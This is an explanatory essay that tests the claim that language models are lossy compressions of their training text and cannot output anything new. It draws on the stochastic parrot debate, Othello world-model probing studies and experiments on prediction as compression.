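# Are language models lossy compressions of their training data, unable to output anything the data lacks?

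## The claim and the background needed to judge it

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers first train the models on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, and people disagree about how far the models' answers can go beyond that writing.

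One view is that a language model is a lossy compression of its training text and cannot output anything that text lacks. Compression means storing data in less space. Lossless compression, as in a ZIP file, allows the original to be restored exactly, while lossy compression, as in a JPEG photograph, allows only an approximate restoration. The writer Ted Chiang made the JPEG comparison famous in a 2023 essay, and people often use it alongside the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined in 2021.

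People also use the idea to settle a practical question, whether a chatbot can help somebody do serious harm.

### The argument in four steps

1. A language model is a lossy compression of its training text.
2. Decompression cannot return what the original lacked.
3. So no output of the model contains information absent from the training data.
4. The data are public, so the model gives a malicious user nothing new.

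Most people who make this claim state only one or two of the four steps and leave the reader to supply the others. A Substack essayist who signs as Ephektikoi gives one of the plainest versions of step 3: "Nothing enters the output that was not in the training text in some form." The sentence is an example of the claim and has no special authority. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, puts the same idea in statistical terms, stating that models "recombine and interpolate" within the range of what they have observed. Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, holds a similar view. In a podcast interview reported in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, he described a language model as a system with a giant memory and giant retrieval ability that does not invent new solutions.

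The link to misuse is older than most of these statements. ZME Science's *Chatbots won't help anyone make weapons of mass destruction*, which discusses OpenAI's 2024 model o1, argued that chatbots rely on existing data and are unlikely to produce anything "genuinely new". People still use step 4. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes alarming chatbot transcripts that biosecurity experts shared with the Times. It reports that sceptics replied that chatbots present information already on the internet, and that a Google spokesperson said some of the material was publicly available.

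Researchers outside that dispute support step 1. Princeton University's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* compares tens of terabytes of raw text with a finished model measured in gigabytes. The peer-reviewed paper behind that post, *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* (Conklin et al., 2026), found that training brings models close to a theoretical limit on compression for predicting what comes next. But the Princeton post attributes to compression both a model's approximate recall of its training text and its ability to answer questions it has never explicitly seen. Anyone arguing from step 1 to step 3 has to explain away that second ability.

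The data processing inequality is a formal counterpart of step 2. Suppose that the world, X, leaves traces in a text, Y, and that a program computes an output, Z, from Y alone. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives the theorem as I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), which means that no processing can make the output more informative about the world than the text was. The theorem applies only if the program has no source of information about X other than Y.

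Some of the best-known sceptics don't go as far as step 3. Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, accepts that generative models produce novelty. His complaint, in The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, is that they cannot identify which of their new outputs are any good, so a valuable one "flickers away and is lost". In his account, discovery requires generating variations, evaluating them and keeping those that pass, and a pure text generator cannot do the evaluation.

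### How a model learns and answers

Software first cuts text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, which are the model's only input and output. The model processes them using its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that the weights hold statistical relationships, not information in the format of a familiar database. In some cases, these relationships are strong enough to reproduce a passage of the training text.

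To make a prediction, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the total. For example, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and after "The kettle is" the network gives "boiling" a score of 2, "empty" 1 and "green" 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it.

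In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model makes these predictions about real text and receives a penalty for each one. If the text continues with "empty", the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "empty", here about 2.0 bits. For "boiling" it would have been 0.6 bits. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and the process repeats on more text. According to LeCun, a typical model is trained on some 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read at twelve hours a day.

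The training procedure neither requires the network to store sentences nor prevents it from doing so. Storing a sentence lowers the penalty on that sentence, while learning a rule lowers the penalty on every sentence that follows the rule. Experiments are needed to determine which of these happens and how often, because calling the model a "compression" does not settle it.

Developers then train the model further. They use replies that people wrote to sample instructions, and people's ratings of the model's own replies, to turn a text predictor into a model that answers questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from a person or from an automatic check, such as a proof checker or a program's tests.

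This later training adds information to the weights that the pretraining text did not supply, namely the judgements of particular raters and a record of which attempts worked. Step 1 leaves these additions out. They may not be improvements. Ephektikoi cites research in which human feedback rewarded replies that matched a user's views over truthful ones.

When the finished model answers, the software usually draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In the kettle example, "green" would turn up about one time in eleven. *LLMs as Lossy Compression of Information* (2025), from Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at, gives the example of a model that is asked repeatedly for a limerick about a horse in a bar and writes a different one almost every time.

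The random numbers used in the draw also come from outside the training text. They add variety but carry no information about anything. They do, however, contradict one common phrasing of the claim. *Photons = Tokens* places models within the "support" of what they have observed, and in probability theory the support is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, because e raised to any power is positive, so every possible string of tokens has some chance of being drawn. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before drawing, but the strings that remain possible still include some that are not in the training text. Taken literally, then, the statement is false, and its defenders must mean something looser, perhaps that nothing *worthwhile* lies outside the range of the training data. Output outside that range is not necessarily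 worthwhile. When Zenil and colleagues showed twenty-six models streams of digits from a fixed class of simple programs, the models mistakenly put probability on continuations that no program in the class ever produces.

A model in use can also draw on more than its weights. Users paste in documents, and the software around the model may let it search the web or run a program and read the result. If a chemist pastes in this morning's measurements and asks for a summary, the summary contains information that no training document held, so step 3, as worded, is false of that reply. In terms of the data processing inequality, such inputs add a second path from the world to the output, which bypasses the training text. Ephektikoi grants that search tools bring in outside material, and objects only that the model cannot independently judge what it retrieves.

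A defender can repair step 3 by counting as data everything the model has ever received, including the pretraining text, the raters' judgements, the prompt and the results of its tools. That version is harder to dismiss and more interesting to test. But the data would then include the chemist's measurements, which are not public, and step 4 assumed that the data were public.

Even if the argument is sound for a bare pretrained network, it may not apply to the products people use. Zenil and colleagues put "lossy compressors" in their title, yet they regard current frontier systems, including Fable and Astra, as no longer purely statistical language models, because developers have added ways of building explicit structures such as programs.

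### Four senses of "absent"

Berzanskis writes in *Was Einstein Just Autocomplete?* that whether a model can produce anything new "depends on what you mean by 'new'". Step 3 similarly depends on what "absent" means, and the word has at least four senses.

In the weakest sense, the training data lacks a sentence if it lacks that exact wording. "The bishop's second-best tuba floated past Prague with the receipt still inside it" has almost certainly never appeared in print before, which is unremarkable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 different strings of twenty tokens, while a training text of 30 trillion tokens contains at most 3 × 10^13 of them. Nearly all the possible strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^50 made sense, the sensible ones would outnumber those in the training text by a factor of more than 10^30. Ephektikoi's essay allows for this with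 the words "in some form", since it expects a model to put old pieces in new orders.

A fact can also be absent from the data in the sense that nobody wrote it down, even though it follows from what people did write. Suppose a parish register records Agnes Holt as the mother of Peter Holt, and a newspaper notice printed thirty years later in another town names the same Peter Holt as the father of Ruth. It follows that Agnes was Ruth's grandmother, but nobody wrote that. "In the data" can reasonably mean either what is written in the documents or everything that follows from them, and whether "the model can only return what was in the data" is true here depends on which meaning the speaker intends. Whether a given model will actually connect the register with the notice is a separate question.

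A third sense covers answers that computing or checking could reach but nobody has worked out. Factoring 8,051 into 83 and 97 takes a few minutes with a pencil, but some numbers with many hundreds of digits have never been factored. Such a number determines its factors, so someone with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from being told them. Anyone else would learn something new, and could confirm the factors with one multiplication.

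The information theorist's meaning of "information" differs from the everyday one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) illustrates the difference with AlphaZero, a program known for playing chess. People say that AlphaZero produced new and unexpected insights into the game. Yet the rules of chess already determine which positions are won, and under the standard theorems, computation cannot add information. The paper concludes that the insights, whatever they are, are neither of the quantities those theorems govern.

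Even a firm sceptic can accept such results. The sociologist of science Harry Collins wrote *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* days after OpenAI reported that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Collins holds that AI cannot make a genuine scientific discovery without taking part in a community of working scientists. But Collins accepts that in a "closed space", with clean data or fixed rules, computers can find things that humans have not found, and even things that humans lack the speed or endurance to find.

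Lastly, some facts are unrelated to anything in the data or the input. Suppose I toss a fair coin in a locked room, look at it and tell no one. A model that answers "heads" will be right half the time, and no amount of training or reasoning can improve those odds. The model can output "it came up heads", but it has no grounds for preferring that to "it came up tails", so a reader learns nothing about the coin from its answer. The data processing inequality applies fully here.

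Real cases of this last kind are harder to identify than the coin example suggests. *Photons = Tokens* gives the results of experiments from 2025 as an example of something out of reach for a model trained only on the web of 2024. That is right for some experiments, but for others, existing theory and earlier measurements already point to the result, or at least make some results much more likely than others. Those cases belong with the examples of Ruth's grandmother or the unfactored number.

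The claim may therefore be true in some senses and false in others, and much of the four-step argument's appeal comes from switching between them. Step 2 is most secure for the coin toss. Step 4 can reassure anyone only if it also holds for facts that scattered documents jointly imply and for answers that nobody has yet worked out, because a malicious user would want those too.

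## What "stochastic parrot" means

Much of the reasoning behind "stochastic parrot" was published a year before the phrase. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. "NLU" stands for natural language understanding.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller separate form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. Meaning connects form to something outside language. They write it as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, or what a speaker wants to get across by using it. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning,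 which stays the same across uses. "It's cold in here" is conventionally a remark about temperature, but the speaker may intend to get somebody to shut a window.

Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only on expressions, never on expressions paired with what speakers intend by them. It is like a person who sees only the first column of a two-column table and must fill in the second. More rows of the first column don't help, so Bender and Koller hold that the amount of text makes no difference.

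Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, alone on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies with great accuracy. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. O handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, O has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did after similar messages. A accepts the reply, but only because A reads meaning into it. Then a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O fails here, they argue, because a useful answer requires connecting words to real sticks and bears.

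Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller let the octopus listen for as long as it liked, so they can't attribute the difference to GPT-2's having too little training text, but their paper allows two other explanations.

Bender and Koller's argument is about models trained only on form, but developers now also train the models people use on images, human ratings and the results of running programs. Bender and Koller exempt systems that also train on material marking how one passage relates to another, and they accept that photographs or records of successful conversations could supply some meaning. Even plain text may contain some. In another of their thought experiments, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub and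 must then run a program without ever having seen one run. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a model could learn the meaning of Java from those tests, provided that its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That condition looks doubtful, because a network receives a lower penalty in training when it predicts a test's expected values more accurately, whether or not its developers built it to recognise tests.

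The other explanation is that a good answer about bears doesn't show understanding. Bender has since argued along these lines in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026), which holds that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. That may be right, but no output could refute it, so it doesn't limit what a model can output.

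### The 2021 paper

Much of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) concerns the energy that training consumes, the prejudices in text from the web, and the research effort that went into beating benchmarks. The parrot comparison appears in section 6, which discusses why people find machine-written text meaningful. According to the paper, people in conversation keep track of what the other person believes and intends. Readers do something similar with an author they have never met, building a partial picture of who wrote the words and what that person wanted to convey. They do this even when the text has no author.

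"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model's text is not based on communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. It argues that the text can't be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine has no ability to do so. The paper defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning". In statistics, "stochastic" describes a process that involves chance.

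The reason given supports the claim that a network lacks communicative intent better than the claim that it lacks a model of the world. It relies on the same inference as step 3 of the four-step argument, from what the data lacked to what the network lacks, but applies it to the inside of the network rather than to its output. Several research groups have checked whether a network has formed a model of some part of the world.

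The paper also gives reasons to doubt that models are harmless. It warns that extremists could use GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, to fill message boards with imaginary supporters, so that recruits would feel they were among like-minded people. It reports that attackers can extract personal details from a model's training data. It rejects the defence that those details were already public, because collecting them and making them available in another way can do further harm. This is an objection to step 4, though people borrow the paper's title to support step 3.

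In the same passage, Bender and colleagues add that users might ask a model for "dangerous knowledge", such as tax avoidance advice. These users would know that the answer was synthetic and not credible, but they could use it for clues about what the training data contains and refine their own searches. This describes the model as an unreliable source that still works as an index. The remark covers only material that somebody has already written.

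### Three claims that share the phrase

Newspapers often explain the phrase as repetition. El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) says that models repeat their training data probabilistically. El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) says that ChatGPT has learned to repeat whatever is most likely in each conversation without understanding any of it.

People now use the phrase to make at least three claims: that language models' words lack meaning, that the models contain no model of the world, and that they can only repeat. The 2021 paper argues for the first two. It reports that models can reproduce pieces of their training data, which is a much weaker claim than that they can do nothing else. It comes closest to the third claim with the word "stitching", but stitching old pieces together produces new wholes. Bender and Koller are more explicit, allowing that the octopus could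 "produce new sentences of the kind B used to produce".

The claim about repetition does not follow from the other two either. A pocket calculator attaches no meaning to numbers, yet it can multiply two that nobody has multiplied before. A program that prints random letters has no model of anything and almost never repeats a page. Bender and Koller give a more telling example, machine translation learned from separate texts in two languages, with no sentence paired to its translation. They write that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, it would follow that accurate translation does not require understanding. They are therefore willing to accept that a system could translate an unfamiliar sentence correctly without understanding anything.

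In one passage, however, Bender and Koller treat a lookup table as the only alternative to understanding. They argue that the octopus, O, could not keep up its pretence indefinitely without learning meaning, because people always have new things to communicate and O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. But a system that had learned general rules about which replies suit which messages would not need such a table, and O already generalises across words that occur in similar contexts.

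Bender's later comments are mostly about whether there is meaning or a mind behind a model's words. In the IEEE Spectrum interview, Bender said that "stochastic parrot" was meant to give people who do not build language technology a vivid picture of what these systems do, but that others had taken it as an insult or a way of belittling the technology. Bender told El País that models only manipulate form, imitating how people use language in many contexts, and told El Español that readers imagine a mind behind the text where none exists. *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview about the metaphor, discusses how careless metaphors and humanlike descriptions can hide harms and let people avoid responsibility for them.

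Paraphrasing "stochastic parrot" as "AI can only repeat" also makes the phrase too broad. The 2021 paper is about language models, and Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to giving them the same label as programs that predict protein shapes or choose moves in Go.

### Do a model's words mean anything?

Some philosophical replies dispute the definition of meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), hold that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, which is how a concept relates to other concepts. For example, people learn the word "bankruptcy" through its connections with debts, courts and creditors rather than by having someone point at a bankruptcy, and text is full of those connections. On this view, researchers can't determine whether a model has meanings from its architecture, training data and training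 objective. They have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

Bender and Koller anticipated something like this. They answer that relations among forms are only a kind of deep syntax and leave out what people use language for. Their answer is persuasive for "coconut" but less so for "bankruptcy" or "prime number".

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), accept that reference to the world matters but question whether models lack it. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on its history and on the community that uses it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" referred to elms because he got it from people whose use of it traced back to the trees. A language model gets "elm" from the same people. By this standard, the octopus's "coconut" could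 refer to coconuts even though O couldn't pick one out. Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that the history of the words may be enough. A doubter can reply that using a community's words takes more than producing them, and that a model may not count as a user.

A language model's output can be useful even if the model means nothing by it. For example, correct directions to the station will get a traveller there even if the machine that printed them doesn't understand them.

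### A board inside the network

The claim about world models is easier to test, at least in a simple setting such as Othello, a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Placing a disc turns over any line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's discs, so one move can change squares all over the board. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves that named squares, without showing it the board or giving it the rules. The model learned to continue games with legal moves with high accuracy. Looking up old games would have helped little, because there are nearly two billion possible games after just twelve moves.

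Othello-GPT might still have relied on superficial regularities in the lists of moves. To find out, Li and colleagues used a probe, a separate program that extracts specific information from the numbers inside a network. At each layer, Othello-GPT represents the game so far as 512 numbers, called activations. From these, the probe predicts whether each of the 64 squares is black, white or empty. A non-linear probe, which can combine the numbers in complicated ways, recovered the board with high accuracy, but a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, did poorly. This left open the objection that a sufficiently flexible probe might be working out the board itself from traces of the moves.

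Neel Nanda and colleagues answered much of this objection in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, so the next move depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, not on their colour. When the researchers relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe worked. The original colour labels had failed because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and a weighted sum cannot make that switch. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer Othello-GPT.

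Li and colleagues also tested whether the network used its stored board to predict moves. They changed the activations partway through the calculation to match a different position, for example one with a disc of the other colour on some square, and then let the calculation finish. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal in the altered position. Nanda and colleagues achieved similar control just by adding and subtracting lists of numbers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the finding with a story about a crow that listens to a game through a window and calls out legal moves. Near its perch, the players find two kinds of seed in a grid that matches their board. Changing the activations is like swapping one seed and hearing the crow's next call change.

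The result holds across several networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models' internal board features closely resembled one another. The researchers also matched those features to the real board without supervision, with up to 99 per cent accuracy. This suggests that a learner may be able to match the columns of the two-column table without seeing any pairs, if the entries in one column relate to each other much as the entries in the other do. Some ambiguity can remain. Reflecting an Othello board across its diagonal leaves the rules and the opening position unchanged, so no number of move lists could distinguish the board from that mirror image.

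So a system trained on form alone can contain a model of a world, and the 2021 paper was wrong to rule this out in principle. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because a list of moves completely determines the position, whereas text about coconuts leaves out most facts about them.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network of the type used in language models on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' later positions very well. They then trained it a little further to predict the force of gravity on a planet, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law. It did badly, and when the researchers looked for a formula that fitted its answers, they got nonsensical laws that changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

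The same study also tested models trained on Othello. When the models had to reconstruct the board, they sometimes got squares wrong in ways that left the list of legal next moves correct. They seemed to treat different boards as equivalent if the same moves were legal on both. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because a probe shows that information about the board is present somewhere in the activations, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a network relies on when it has to learn a new task from limited data.

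Their work is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning the underlying mechanism, but it doesn't support the claim that models only repeat their training data. The orbit network correctly predicted trajectories that were not in that data, without using Newton's law. It did poorly when the researchers tested it on forces instead of positions.

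## In what sense a language model is a compression of text

The parrot comparison is mainly about what a model's words mean. The claim that a model is a lossy compression of its training text is easier to check, because compression has an exact definition and researchers can measure it in bits.

### How prediction shortens a file

An efficient code gives short symbols to common things. In Morse code, E is a single dot, while Q takes four signals. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 that a token with probability p should ideally take log2(1/p) bits. A token with probability 1/2 therefore takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. This is the same quantity as the penalty a model receives in pretraining.

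Suppose a message reads "Thank you very much", and a model predicts its four tokens like this:

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Thank | 1/64 | 6.00 |
| you | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| very | 1/8 | 3.00 |
| much | 15/16 | 0.09 |

The whole message takes about 9.3 bits. A code that treated all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary as equally likely would need about 62. A slightly worse model, which gave each of the four tokens half the probability the first model did, would need one more bit per token, or about 13.3 bits in total.

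Nobody can send 0.19 of a bit, so the coder encodes the message as a whole, using a method called arithmetic coding. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible first token, each as wide as that token's probability. It then divides the slice for "Thank", which is 1/64 wide, among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues. After four tokens the remaining slice is about 0.0016 wide, the product of the four probabilities. The coder then writes enough binary digits to identify that slice, here no more than 11. The receiver has the same model and can compute the same slices, so it can use the digits to recover "Thank", then "you", and so on. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and shows that the rounding adds less than two bits to an entire text, however long it is.

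Pretraining lowers the average penalty per token, which is also the average code length per token. Learning to predict text and learning to compress it are therefore the same task, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, describes pretraining as training "a compressor (or, equivalently, predictor)". It reports average penalties per token of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model on some of the company's own source code, held out of training. The recent model therefore needs about 23 per cent fewer bits per token than GPT-3.5.

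*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the figures, relays the concern that part of that drop could come from a change in how the software cuts text into tokens. Measuring bits per byte instead of per token avoids the problem. *Parameter Golf*, an account of six weeks spent building small models, uses this measure. A model that gives every byte value equal probability needs 8 bits per byte of text, and OpenAI's baseline model needed about 1.22.

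These tests use text that was not in the models' training data. Memorized documents would help little with such text, so a low score is evidence that a model has learned patterns that also apply to new text. The method still works when a text is surprising. If the message had been "Thank you very little", and the model had given "little" a probability of 1/1,024, the code would have grown to about 19 bits, and the receiver would still have recovered every word.

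A model's score as a compressor also leaves out much of what the finished product can do. According to the commentary, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores though they are almost three years apart, and most of the progress between them came from later training and reasoning. OpenAI also notes that reasoning step by step before answering greatly increases a model's abilities but does not improve its score.

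### The cost of the model

The receiver can't decode anything without the model, so a fair count of the bits includes the model. This is called a two-part code, and its length is L(M) + L(D|M), where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(D|M) is the number needed to describe the data to someone who already has the model. A more elaborate model usually increases L(M) and reduces L(D|M).

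Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3 per cent of its size, compared with 32.3 per cent for the standard compression program gzip. But Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the weights and compressed text together were about 140 times as large as the original file. The researchers also trained a network with only 3.2 million parameters on part of the same Wikipedia text. With that network, the weights and compressed text together came to 17.7 per cent of the original size. A large model saves space overall only when there are terabytes of data to compress.

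The sender can also avoid sending the weights. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training program. The sender codes a stretch of text with the current network, both sides train on that stretch, and they repeat this until the text runs out. The full message is the coded text plus a short program, and the receiver ends up with the complete text and a trained model.

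A model, a coder and the file the coder writes together preserve a text losslessly, but the weights alone are a lossy record of the training text. People often confuse these two statements. Step 1 of the four-step argument is about the weights.

A rough calculation shows how much of the training text a model's weights must lose. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model with 32 billion parameters, pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. At two bytes per parameter, the weights occupy 64 gigabytes. Assuming an average of four bytes of text per token, the training text came to 22 terabytes, about 340 times the size of the weights. The ratio would be about 260 to 1 at three bytes per token and about 430 to 1 at five.

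That leaves less than a tenth of a bit of storage for each token. Even if the 22 terabytes of text were compressed losslessly at the rate Chinchilla achieved on Wikipedia, they would take up 1.8 terabytes, 28 times the size of the weights. The weights therefore can't contain the whole text unless it is far more repetitive than Wikipedia, and the Olmo team had removed duplicates. The ratio isn't a measure of what was lost, so researchers have to measure how much text a parameter can store.

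Step 2 of the argument, that decompression cannot return what the original lacked, applies to a decoder working on a file made by compressing an original. There is no such file when a chatbot writes. Sampling from a model is equivalent to giving the arithmetic decoder a string of random bits. A random number between 0 and 1 lands in each slice with a probability equal to the slice's width, so each text comes out with exactly the probability the model assigns it. The output therefore has no original to match. Information theory does limit what can be learned from such output, but those limits don't follow from the claim that the model is only decompressing.

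Delétang and colleagues also turned gzip into a text generator, by giving higher probability to characters that added less to the length of the compressed file. When they supplied the start of a Wikipedia passage on the House of Lords, gzip continued it with strings of jumbled letters, while Chinchilla wrote fluent sentences about peers and their titles, none of which matched the rest of the passage. Both programs are compressors, so knowing that a program is a compressor tells us very little about what it will write.

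### A text model on photographs and speech

Delétang and colleagues tested how well Chinchilla, which was trained on websites, books and code, could compress photographs and recorded speech. If its ability to compress came only from what its training documents said, it should be useless on such data. They cut the photographs into 32-by-64-pixel greyscale patches and the speech into pieces of about 64 milliseconds. Each patch or piece was 2,048 bytes long. They converted the bytes into characters the model could read, used its predictions to drive an arithmetic coder, and separately stored the few bits that the conversion dropped.

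According to the paper's abstract, Chinchilla compressed the photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size and the speech to 16.4 per cent. The paper's detailed results give 48.0 and 21.0 per cent. On either set of figures, Chinchilla did better than the image format PNG, which reduced the photographs to 58.5 per cent, and the audio format FLAC, which reduced the speech to about 30 per cent. These comparisons don't count Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes of weights.

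The researchers attribute the result to in-context learning, in which the model picks up patterns in the first part of a sequence and uses them to predict the rest, with no change to its weights. Consistent with this, compression improved as a sequence went on. Small networks that the researchers had trained only on Wikipedia did not adapt in this way, and roughly doubled the size of the photographs. *Scaling Laws for LLM Based Data Compression* suggests that pretraining may also teach a model statistical habits common to many kinds of natural data, such as a few values being very frequent and most being rare. It leaves separating the two causes to later work.

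Some websites might have contained images or sound encoded as text, though Delétang and colleagues consider this unlikely to matter. If they are right, Chinchilla learned from text how to find regularities in other kinds of data too. A store of paraphrased web pages would not help predict the next pixel. But random bytes didn't shrink at all, because no lossless method can shorten every file. When Chinchilla had to complete photographs from the left-hand part of each row, its pictures were less noisy than gzip's but still incoherent. In compression, by contrast, each detail came from the photograph itself, through the code.

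### What training discards

Conklin and colleagues, who found that training brings models close to a theoretical limit on compression, use "lossy compression" in yet another sense. They measure how much a network's activations reveal about the passage it is reading, rather than how much of the training text its weights hold. For example, a network predicting what follows "The 14:05 to Leeds broke down, so the passengers" needs the breakdown but can probably do without the departure time.

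The theory behind this is called the information bottleneck. Let X be the text so far, Y the text that follows and Z the activations. The best Z minimises I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z), where I is mutual information. The first term measures how much information the network retains about the text so far, and the second measures how much of that information helps with prediction. β sets how many bits of retained information one bit of predictive information offsets. When β is close to zero, the best Z retains nothing about X.

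Conklin and colleagues followed OLMo2, an earlier open model, through pretraining. In the version with 7 billion parameters, the network's information about the coming text rose quickly at first. The network then lost information about the preceding text for most of its training. A version with 1 billion parameters completed the first phase but not the second. Across 47 open models, those with more predictive information per bit retained tended to score higher on six benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52. Models that retained more information about individual tokens tended to score slightly lower.

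These are correlations, and the estimates rely on very short contexts, mostly of one to three tokens. Even so, they suggest that a network that discards the right information handles unfamiliar questions better, whereas a copy of a photograph gets worse as more information is discarded.

Compression might also steer a model towards the truth, because one rule of arithmetic covers every right answer, whereas each random mistake needs its own entry. The shortest description of a mixed set of answers should therefore favour the right ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with an error. A model that copied the frequencies in its data would give half its probability to the correct solution and half to all the possible errors combined.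 When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 per cent of its probability. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution on the same data.

When all the errors followed a single false rule, the models generally showed no preference for the truth at any size. One type of false rule was an exception, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it.

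An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper attributed the preference for correct answers to compression. The revised version withdraws that claim because two experiments meant to isolate the effect measured something else. They compared the right answer with one wrong answer at a time. If the right answer has half of the probability and ten wrong answers share the other half, the right answer is far more probable than each of them, even in a model that has no preference. Krestnikov now calls compression "motivation, not a measured mechanism". The remaining result is modest and concerns models far smaller than commercial ones. Their output can be more accurate than the data they learned from, but they will usually reproduce a falsehood that the data repeats consistently.

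### Chiang's blurry JPEG

The popular version of the argument comes from Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. The essay opens with an incident from 2013, when workers at a German construction company photocopied the floor plan of a house whose three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three were labelled 14.13. To save space, the photocopier had stored a single image for patches that looked alike and used it for all three labels. The numbers were sharp, so nobody could have told from the copy alone that two were wrong.

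Chiang then asks readers to imagine that they are about to lose the internet for ever and have a server with room for only one per cent of the web. They write a program that finds statistical regularities in the text and stores those instead of the words. They can no longer look up exact quotations, but they can ask questions and get the gist. Chiang thinks ChatGPT is much like this, a blurred copy that doesn't look blurred because its sentences are grammatical. In his view, its inventions are compression artifacts, like the false room sizes, because a program that rebuilds text after discarding 99 per cent of it is bound to make a good deal up.

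The essay explains ChatGPT's more playful writing as interpolation. When an image program has lost a pixel, it fills the gap with the average of the nearby pixels. When ChatGPT is asked to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, it supposedly interpolates in a similar way between two points in "lexical space".

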